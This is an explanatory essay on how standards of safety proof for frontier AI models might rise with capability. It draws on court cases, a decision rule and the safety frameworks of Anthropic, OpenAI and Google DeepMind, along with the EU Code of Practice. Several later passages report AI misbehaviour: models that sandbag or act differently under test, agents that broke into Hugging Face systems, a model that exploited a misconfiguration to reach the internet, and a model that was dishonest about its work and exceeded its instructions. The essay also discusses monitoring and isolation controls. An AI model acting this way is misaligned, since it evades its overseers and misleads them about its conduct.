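# Standards of proof that rise with the capability of a frontier AI model

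## What it means for proof to rise with capability

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Some proposals for governing these models would require stronger evidence of safety as capability grows. A developer about to train or release an unusually capable model would have to show more, and leave less doubt, than the developer of a modest one. Several AI companies have put versions of this idea into their own policies, and some researchers want governments to put it into law. Authorities already sort medical devices, dangerous pathogens and aircraft systems by the harm they could do, and set stricter requirements for those that could do the most.

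Much of the difficulty lies in what "more" means. The vocabulary for discussing it comes partly from courts and partly from safety engineering.

### Standards, burdens, tiers and gradients

A standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker must be in a claim before acting on it. In an American lawsuit over money, the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than false, while in a criminal trial the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, Chief Justice Burger explained that these standards divide the risk of a mistake between the two sides. Parties to a money dispute share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it.

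The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence, and that side loses if its evidence falls short. A prosecutor who presents no evidence loses even if the defendant never speaks. The burden and the standard of proof can change independently. Suppose a law let every training run proceed unless a regulator could show, with 99% confidence, that the model would cause a catastrophe. The standard would be very high, but it would give the public little protection because the regulator would have to meet it.

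Many writers on frontier AI put the burden of proof on developers. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) uses nuclear power as one model, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less than once every 10,000 years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have governments decide how much harm is tolerable and developers show that they stay within that limit. *Taking control* (2023) criticizes company policies built around tests for dangerous capabilities for reversing the burden, because a company may keep scaling up until the danger is already there.

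One reason for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this point from Judge Weeramantry, who dissented when New Zealand tried to reopen its *Nuclear Tests* case. He argued that where damage may be irreversible, the party threatening it often has most of the relevant facts. Developers do know more about their models than anyone else, but the analogy is imperfect because they do not understand in detail how the models work, so no one knows some of the relevant facts.

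A capability tier is a range of actual or expected model ability to which an authority attaches requirements. Driving licences work in a similar way, since someone licensed to drive a car must pass a further test before driving a lorry. The gradient is how much more proof the authority demands from one tier to the next. If it accepts a 10% chance of harm in one tier and 1% in the tier above, the doubt it tolerates falls tenfold. A scheme can have many tiers but no gradient if each tier adds protective measures without requiring more confidence.

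### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A fireworks organiser might argue that spectators are safe because they stand further away than debris can fall, offer test firings as evidence, and limit the claim to evenings with little wind.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. The paper sketches a safety case for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use.

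- The scope describes the model and its safeguards, and sets an expiry condition: after a year's worth of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, or further training that uses more than 10% of the original computation, the developer must write a new case.
- The objective is a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.
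- The evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

Buhl and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim it would suffice for a real model. They also insist that a safety case must explain why following a company's policy keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that the company followed it. Critics in other industries have complained that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they are effective.

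Who sets the objective matters, and proposals differ on this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adopts a definition from the *International AI Safety Report* under which the regulator sets the maximum risk and the developer argues that its product stays below it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a hypothetical single joint project to build very advanced AI, in which the project's board sets the maximum risk. Technical teams would have to bring the board a new safety case before passing each predefined threshold.

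### What places a model in a tier

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish several kinds of threshold that could trigger scrutiny and give each a different role.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It serves as a crude proxy for what the finished model can do. Developers can estimate a run's computation before it begins, so a threshold works well for excluding small runs and letting regulators focus on the rest.

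A capability threshold is an ability that moves a model into a higher tier once the model has it, or once the developer can no longer rule it out. A typical example is the ability to give a novice effective help with a biological weapon. Under such a rule, the developer may go ahead if the model is below the threshold or if adequate safety measures are in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind by the time Koessler and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's policy uses numbered AI safety levels.

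A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be before an authority refuses to accept it. It comes closest to what people care about. Koessler and colleagues regard it as the better test in principle, but they think methods for estimating AI risk are too immature for regulators to rely on it heavily. A model's abilities are easier to measure than the harm that will follow from them.

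The paper therefore suggests using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. A regulator might decide that the chance of an AI-enabled biological attack must stay below 1 in 100,000, ask experts what model capability would push the chance above that level, and require extra measures for models that have it. The regulator could then use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test for that capability. Each step from risk to capability to compute makes measurement easier but adds another guess about how the measurement relates to risk.

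### Three meanings of "stricter"

A policy that is stricter at higher tiers may require more safeguards, allow less risk, or require more confidence that the risk is as low as the developer claims.

Company policies are clearest about safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules for models at its "Critical" capability level. These models need extra safety and security controls during development, even if OpenAI never releases them, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified controls that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can find that safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The quoted passages put no number on "sufficiently" and do not require the group to be more certain at one capability level than at another.

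A Dutch rule for nuclear installations, which Koessler and colleagues use as an example, lowers the accepted risk as the number of potential deaths grows. The tolerated frequency of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. AI proposals have tended to vary the accepted risk by type of harm instead. Wasil and colleagues offer illustrative ceilings of 1 in 100,000 for catastrophic loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They apply these ceilings to advanced AI generally, without separate figures for each level of capability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also suggests tolerating less risk of irreversible loss of control than of concentration of power.

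Confidence in a claim is harder to separate from the claim itself, because both can be expressed as probabilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow. The prediction is the claim, and confidence in it comes from the forecaster's record of being right 19 times in 20. Similarly, a developer can make a strong claim with a weak argument or a more modest claim with a better one, and how safe people should believe the system to be depends on both the claim and the strength of the argument.

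An authority may gain very little if it lowers the accepted risk at each tier but doesn't require more confidence in the developer's argument. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. Reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, but fear that the true chance is 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Lowering the claimed chance to 1 in a million barely changes the total, while raising the reviewers' confidence to 99% reduces it to about 1 in 9,000.

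### The simplest argument for a gradient

Barrett and colleagues argue that the more harm a system could do, the more confidence its safety case needs, so engineers can stop their assurance work earlier on a less dangerous system. A short calculation supports this.

Suppose an authority must approve or refuse a model. If the model is safe, approval brings a benefit B. If it is not, approval brings a harm H. Refusal brings nothing either way. Call the probability that the model is harmful p. Approval is then worth, on average,

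(1 − p) × B − p × H.

This is above zero when B is greater than p × (B + H), so the authority should approve only if

p < B / (B + H).

If B and H are equal, the limit is one half, the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". The limit falls as H grows. Burger stated the same principle, that the two sides should not share the risk of error equally when one could suffer a much greater injury.

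| Harm H if the model is unsafe | Highest acceptable probability of harm when B = 1 | Confidence in safety this requires | Benefit B that would keep the limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 11 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 111 |

The last column shows that the required confidence depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If a model that could do eleven times the damage would also bring eleven times the good, the required confidence stays at 90%. The argument for a rising standard therefore assumes that potential harm grows faster than potential benefit as models become more capable. That is plausible if the worst outcomes include very large numbers of deaths, but it is a judgment about the world that cannot be derived from the formula. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify looser thresholds. Governments that estimate B and H differently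 will get different limits from the same rule.

Giving refusal a value of zero is also a simplification. If refusal causes a loss C, perhaps because patients wait longer for a useful drug, the limit rises to (B + C) / (B + H). With B = 1, H = 99 and C = 4, an authority should accept up to a 5% chance of harm instead of 1%. If refusal only delays approval and the authority can still get half the benefit after another six months of testing, C is −0.5 and the limit drops to 0.5%.

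The calculation also averages catastrophes in with smaller harms, so ten times the harm calls for a limit roughly ten times lower. The Dutch nuclear rule lowers the limit much faster as the harm grows, which suggests that its makers thought one accident with a thousand deaths was worse than a thousand accidents with one death each.

Applying the rule requires a value for p. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate confidence in a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, 99.9% overall would require nearly 99.99% in each. Every component of their fragment had to hold, and they note that a case with several independent arguments for one claim might do better. In an earlier study that interviewed 19 practitioners about safety cases, 13 had a poor opinion of putting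 numbers on confidence and one had a good opinion. The rule is a decent guide to which way the standard should move, but a weak source of exact percentages.

Evidence can also prove only so much. Burger's court raised the standard for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital above "more likely than not", but declined to require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", in part because psychiatrists might never be able to prove dangerousness to that level. If the standard for the most capable AI models rises beyond what anyone can demonstrate, it amounts to a ban on those models. Some supporters of such a standard would accept a ban, but they should argue for it openly.

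### Whether one fixed standard is enough

A rival view holds that the standard of proof need not rise with capability, because a more capable model will need more evidence to meet the same standard.

English family courts have argued over a close parallel, which is whether a graver allegation of child abuse requires a higher standard of proof. In a 2005 case summarised by the Law Gazette, Lord Justice Richards described a single civil standard applied flexibly, so that the more serious the allegation or its consequences, the stronger the evidence had to be. Three years later, in the House of Lords' decision in *Re B*, Baroness Hale held that the standard in care cases was the simple balance of probabilities and that seriousness made no difference to it, as the New Law Journal's *Family law* digest (2008) records. The judge still weighs how likely such an event is in the first place. According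 to a summary of *Re B* by 4PB, a barristers' chambers, the Lords saw no necessary connection between how serious an allegation is and how probable it is.

Under a fixed standard of proof, the strength of evidence required depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before testing. Suppose an authority requires the chance that a model is unsafe to be below 1%. If reviewers put that chance at 2% for a modest model before testing, the test results must be about twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If they start at 50% for a much more capable model, the results must be more than 99 times as likely from a safe model. The evidence must be about fifty times as strong to meet the same standard.

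According to Buhl and colleagues, developers of weaker models can argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm. Once a model crosses dangerous capability thresholds, that argument no longer works, and the developer must show that controls prevent it from causing such harm, that it reliably does not misuse its abilities, or that other trusted AI systems have judged it safe. Methods for supporting these arguments are much less mature, partly because a capable model may behave differently when it is being tested.

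Both views therefore predict heavier demands on more capable models, and over much of the range they would be hard to tell apart. They give different results when the harm from failure grows but its probability does not. Suppose two models each have a 0.5% chance of being unsafe and a benefit of 1, but failure would cause a harm of 99 for the first and 999 for the second. Both pass under a fixed 1% limit, but the second fails under the B/(B + H) rule, which sets its limit at 0.1%.

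A defender of the fixed standard can reply that an authority could hold expected deaths constant instead of the probability of an event. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch treats an event with a thousand deaths and an event with a million alike, since both count as "1,000 or more". A yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of a thousand deaths is an expected 0.0001 deaths a year. To stay within that limit, a model that could kill a million people would need a yearly probability of doing so no higher than 1 in 10 billion. A fixed limit on expected deaths therefore requires much lower probabilities as the possible death toll rises, so part of the disagreement is over which quantity to hold constant.

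Later English case law offers a way to use both views. The UK Supreme Court's summary of *Re S-B*, a 2009 care case, describes the balance of probabilities as settled law. But under the judgment itself, on vLex, that fixed standard applies to past facts, while for predictions a lower likelihood is enough to justify protecting the child when the feared harm is graver. Approving a frontier model involves both kinds of question. Whether a developer ran the tests and got the results it reports is a question of past fact, and one standard could apply at every tier. Whether the model will cause a catastrophe once thousands of companies are using it is a prediction, and there is a much stronger case for letting the gravity of that harm affect how much doubt an authority tolerates.

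## The thresholds AI companies set for themselves, and the EU rules behind them

The company that builds a frontier model mostly decides for itself how much doubt about safety to tolerate. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, which describe the model abilities that worry them and how they will respond when a model acquires one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, safeguards for deployment in all twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Its revisions show how hard it is to set a standard of proof before knowing what the evidence will look like.

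### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched levels of capability with the protections that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

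Anthropic applied the policy by comparing a model's test results with capability thresholds to decide whether the model was safely below them. At first it relied on tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0, from October 2024, instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this was because fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early. Version 2.0 also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. These changes made it clearer that Anthropic carried the burden of proof, but removed a number that outsiders could have checked.

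When a company must rule out a dangerous ability to keep a model in a lower tier, inconclusive tests count against the model. Suppose testers estimate a 20% chance that a model could seriously help a novice build a weapon. The model would stay in the lower tier if the higher one applied only to models with a proven ability, but under this rule it moves up unless the company accepts that 20% chance. The rule therefore sets a standard of proof for staying in the lower tier, and that standard becomes harder to meet as models approach the threshold, even if its wording never changes.

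In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The protections include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

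Eight days before that release, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. It reasoned that this weapons threat involved large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a theft by one of a few employees would hardly affect it. That may well be right, but Anthropic redefined the safeguards for a tier just before its first model entered it, without needing any outside body to agree.

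Anthropic required a different kind of proof for danger that comes from the model itself. Version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully automate entry-level AI research. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic then had to produce an affirmative case that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The threshold raised the requirements for both safeguards and proof. Anthropic can test a claim about its filters by paying people to try to break them, but it has no comparable way to test a claim about what a model is trying to do. The policy did not specify how confident anyone had to be in the affirmative case.

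### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

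Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument fits the decision rule from the previous section, because the acceptable probability of harm goes up if pausing makes the world less safe. Its weak point is that the developer itself estimates how much less safe pausing would make the world, and a developer that wants to release a model has an obvious reason to believe that its rivals are reckless.

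Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The requirement for a strong argument about a given model could therefore become discretionary from one month to the next because a rival had caught up.

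"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost of the humans, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes largely from automation. In Anthropic's example, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective computation grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, and effective computation would grow 81-fold.

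Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, clarified how that second route applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have cut annual growth from ninefold to threefold, and AI doing research restored it to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. The threshold would still not count as crossed, because the overall rate would be no faster than before. Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady overall rate may not indicate. Its strictest conditions might therefore not apply even if its models did most of the work of keeping progress on trend, as long as they could not yet replace the whole research staff.

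The industry-wide recommendations are where Anthropic comes closest to describing a gradient in proof.

| Capability | What a developer should argue | How Anthropic describes the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | A strong argument |
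| Standing in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Nor will well-resourced groups | A strong argument, with similar measures held to a higher standard |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Possibly simple at first, resting on what the model cannot do; later also monitoring and evidence about its tendencies |
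| Automating the work of top research teams | Neither state-backed users, insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe | A strong argument, with "very high evidentiary standards" for threats from AI |

Every row calls for a strong argument, and the rows differ most in the opponent the developer must consider. At the highest level, the opponents include the best-funded governments and the developer's own chief executive, so an equally strong argument has to support a much harder claim.

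Only the last row explicitly raises the standard of evidence, mainly because AI systems at that stage may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be good at deception. The developer therefore has to consider that the systems could have manipulated its evidence. The standard of proof might need to rise for that reason even if the potential harm stayed the same.

Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its present protections, but for future levels it now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks.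 If a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important material, at least one outside reviewer must examine it. Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly, but the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their verdict before going ahead.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working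 attacks on them, without human help.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or expert consultation. If the group decides a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards perform and what risk remains. OpenAI treats the result of any single ability test as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, evaluators must work around this or assume a conservative upper bound on its ability.

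OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. It defines "sufficient" in the same words at both levels, so a Critical model needs proof earlier but not stronger proof. The framework does ask for more evidence when a model rated High or Critical in any area can also carry out a long harmful operation without human direction. OpenAI says it would then require a report on safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse.

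Like Anthropic, OpenAI can adjust its rules in response to rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

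Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0, as quoted by METR, defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing is done to reduce it. The framework has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The first level for weapons concerns models that help people with low to medium resources and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines probability and severity, as a risk threshold would, but the quoted passage does not specify how much is unacceptable.

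Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, and when a model reaches one, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. When it introduced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, the company said that it reviewed a safety case before external launch once a model reached a relevant capability level. It extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models at the advanced machine-learning research levels. The standard of proof clearly rises when a model reaches these levels, because a model below them needs no safety case. Above that point, the company requires each time that the remaining risk be manageable, and its own reviewers decide what counts as manageable.

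### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assesses how much these documents commit companies to. It scores all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

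Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only due to impossibly strict criteria. Even the best existing practice is weaker on proof. The same company would have scored just 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, compared with 54% on safeguards and 75% on governance.

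Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders must infer the accepted risk from the safeguards a company chooses, and cannot easily see when it has relaxed its standard. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. This matters for any rule that requires developers to rule out dangers, since they cannot rule out one they have not thought of. The researchers found little on loss of control beyond open research directions.

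The frameworks also gave little detail on who would check the evidence. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" when describing the most important decisions, including whether to pause.

The study has limits that its researchers acknowledge. It scored written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. It checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring took judgement. The criteria also come from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos, one of the study's researchers, and his colleagues, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would lose marks for that alone. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood before Anthropic's rewrite. On standards of proof, though, a direct reading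 of the frameworks supports the low marks.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

What a company does when a model reaches the top tier matters more than its written rules. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity, its top tier. It began applying its strictest controls to Astra before settling the question, as a rule-out test requires.

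Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller training runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". In holding the run, OpenAI was requiring proof rather than adding another layer of protection.

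The monitoring rules also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue. When an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary reaches staff, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI applied this rule to training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. After the 7 August finding, it extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before wider use within the company.

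OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, still referred to "preliminary evidence". OpenAI reported a firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. After further tests, the company now believed that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical in any area.

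OpenAI had committed to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate controls, and that commitment now applied. The company stopped much of its development, but not all of it. By mid-August some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused until engineers had upgraded their environments. OpenAI released the model in September. Because OpenAI writes the standard, decides when it is complete and judges its own compliance, outsiders have little way to tell whether the halt was long enough.

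The framework was also behind schedule. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 19 August, less than two weeks before Astra's designation, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. A tier can still serve as an alarm before the company writes requirements for it, but until then no one can know what proof would be enough.

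In September, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Around the same time, the company dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, but it is a good example of a company withholding a model because of evidence about its behaviour rather than its abilities.

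On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than the existing framework. The company now believed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". Applying safety cases to training stretches the concept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to deployment in a given context, whereas a system in training is still changing while the argument for its safety is being made.

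OpenAI also admitted that it would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. If so, proof becomes harder to produce just as a rising standard would require more of it.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and how they investigate misbehaviour. Developers should measure a model's alignment, watch for signs that it is gaming tests or knows it is being tested, and avoid training on its written reasoning, which monitors rely on. Staff should record dissenting views about what could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all approve the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the full set a good aspirational list. He doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently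 advanced system, and worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when safeguards stopped it. That would matter for proof, because blocked attempts are better evidence of a model's tendencies than successful ones.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, after adding safeguards and cutting frontier training off from the internet. The company itself judged that its safeguards were good enough to restart. Later that month, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, as Jaspreet Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

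By 18 November OpenAI was describing the new approach as current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". A model needs one safety review before internal use and another before public release. In the research stage OpenAI is less certain about alignment and relies on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more people and systems, the argument that it is safe depends increasingly on evidence that it behaves well. Much of the increase in required evidence therefore comes from wider access, and OpenAI has not published a scale showing how much more evidence a stronger model needs at the same stage.

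OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal of 30 November, ties proof to capability more directly. It suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, under standards common to all developers. OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. The main requirement for passing the first threshold would be to show that people can still monitor the model, since monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

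Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a developer can track throughout training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, covers the objections. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the scores come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

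InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Both companies have slowed down voluntarily in 2026, but neither was following a published rule that specified how long the delay would last or what evidence would end it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union now accepts parts of these voluntary frameworks as evidence of legal compliance. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that models above a compute threshold fall into this category. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one recognised way to show compliance.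 GovAI credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for the EU's rules and for laws in California and New York.

A company that signs the chapter must write a framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each systemic risk it identifies, the company must define tiers based on model capabilities, and it may add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the company has to define it in advance.

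The Code does not say where the tiers fall. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets an example tier for cyberattacks at a model that succeeds half the time on offensive tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. Under the template, a company must have security that can stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights before it develops such a model. Before releasing the model, it must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient. Another company could set its tier at twenty hours and still meet the Code's requirement to have one, if it could justify the choice.

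The Code comes closest to regulating proof in its rules on safety margins. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave room for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. For example, testers may not have found everything a model can do, or users may find ways to disable the protections. Suppose tests show that a model can manage five-hour tasks, and past experience suggests that such tests can understate ability by half. The model might then be able to manage ten-hour tasks, so a company using METR's eight-hour tier should treat the model as having reached it. A company with better tests could justify a smaller margin and keep the model in the lower tier for longer, which gives it a reason to gather better evidence.

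The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk, so a more serious risk could justify a wider margin. But it does not require companies to widen the margin by a set amount at each tier, so two companies could apply the Code in good faith and demand very different levels of confidence in the same model.

Duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed thoroughly and found acceptable. Under METR's template, the company need not repeat its full risk assessment of such a model at least every six months, as it would for its most capable model, or give independent evaluators access to it. The company can therefore reuse old proof for a model that adds nothing dangerous and focus its effort on models that do. This makes sense only if companies can tell that two models are equally safe, which is harder when the new model may behave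 differently when it is being tested.

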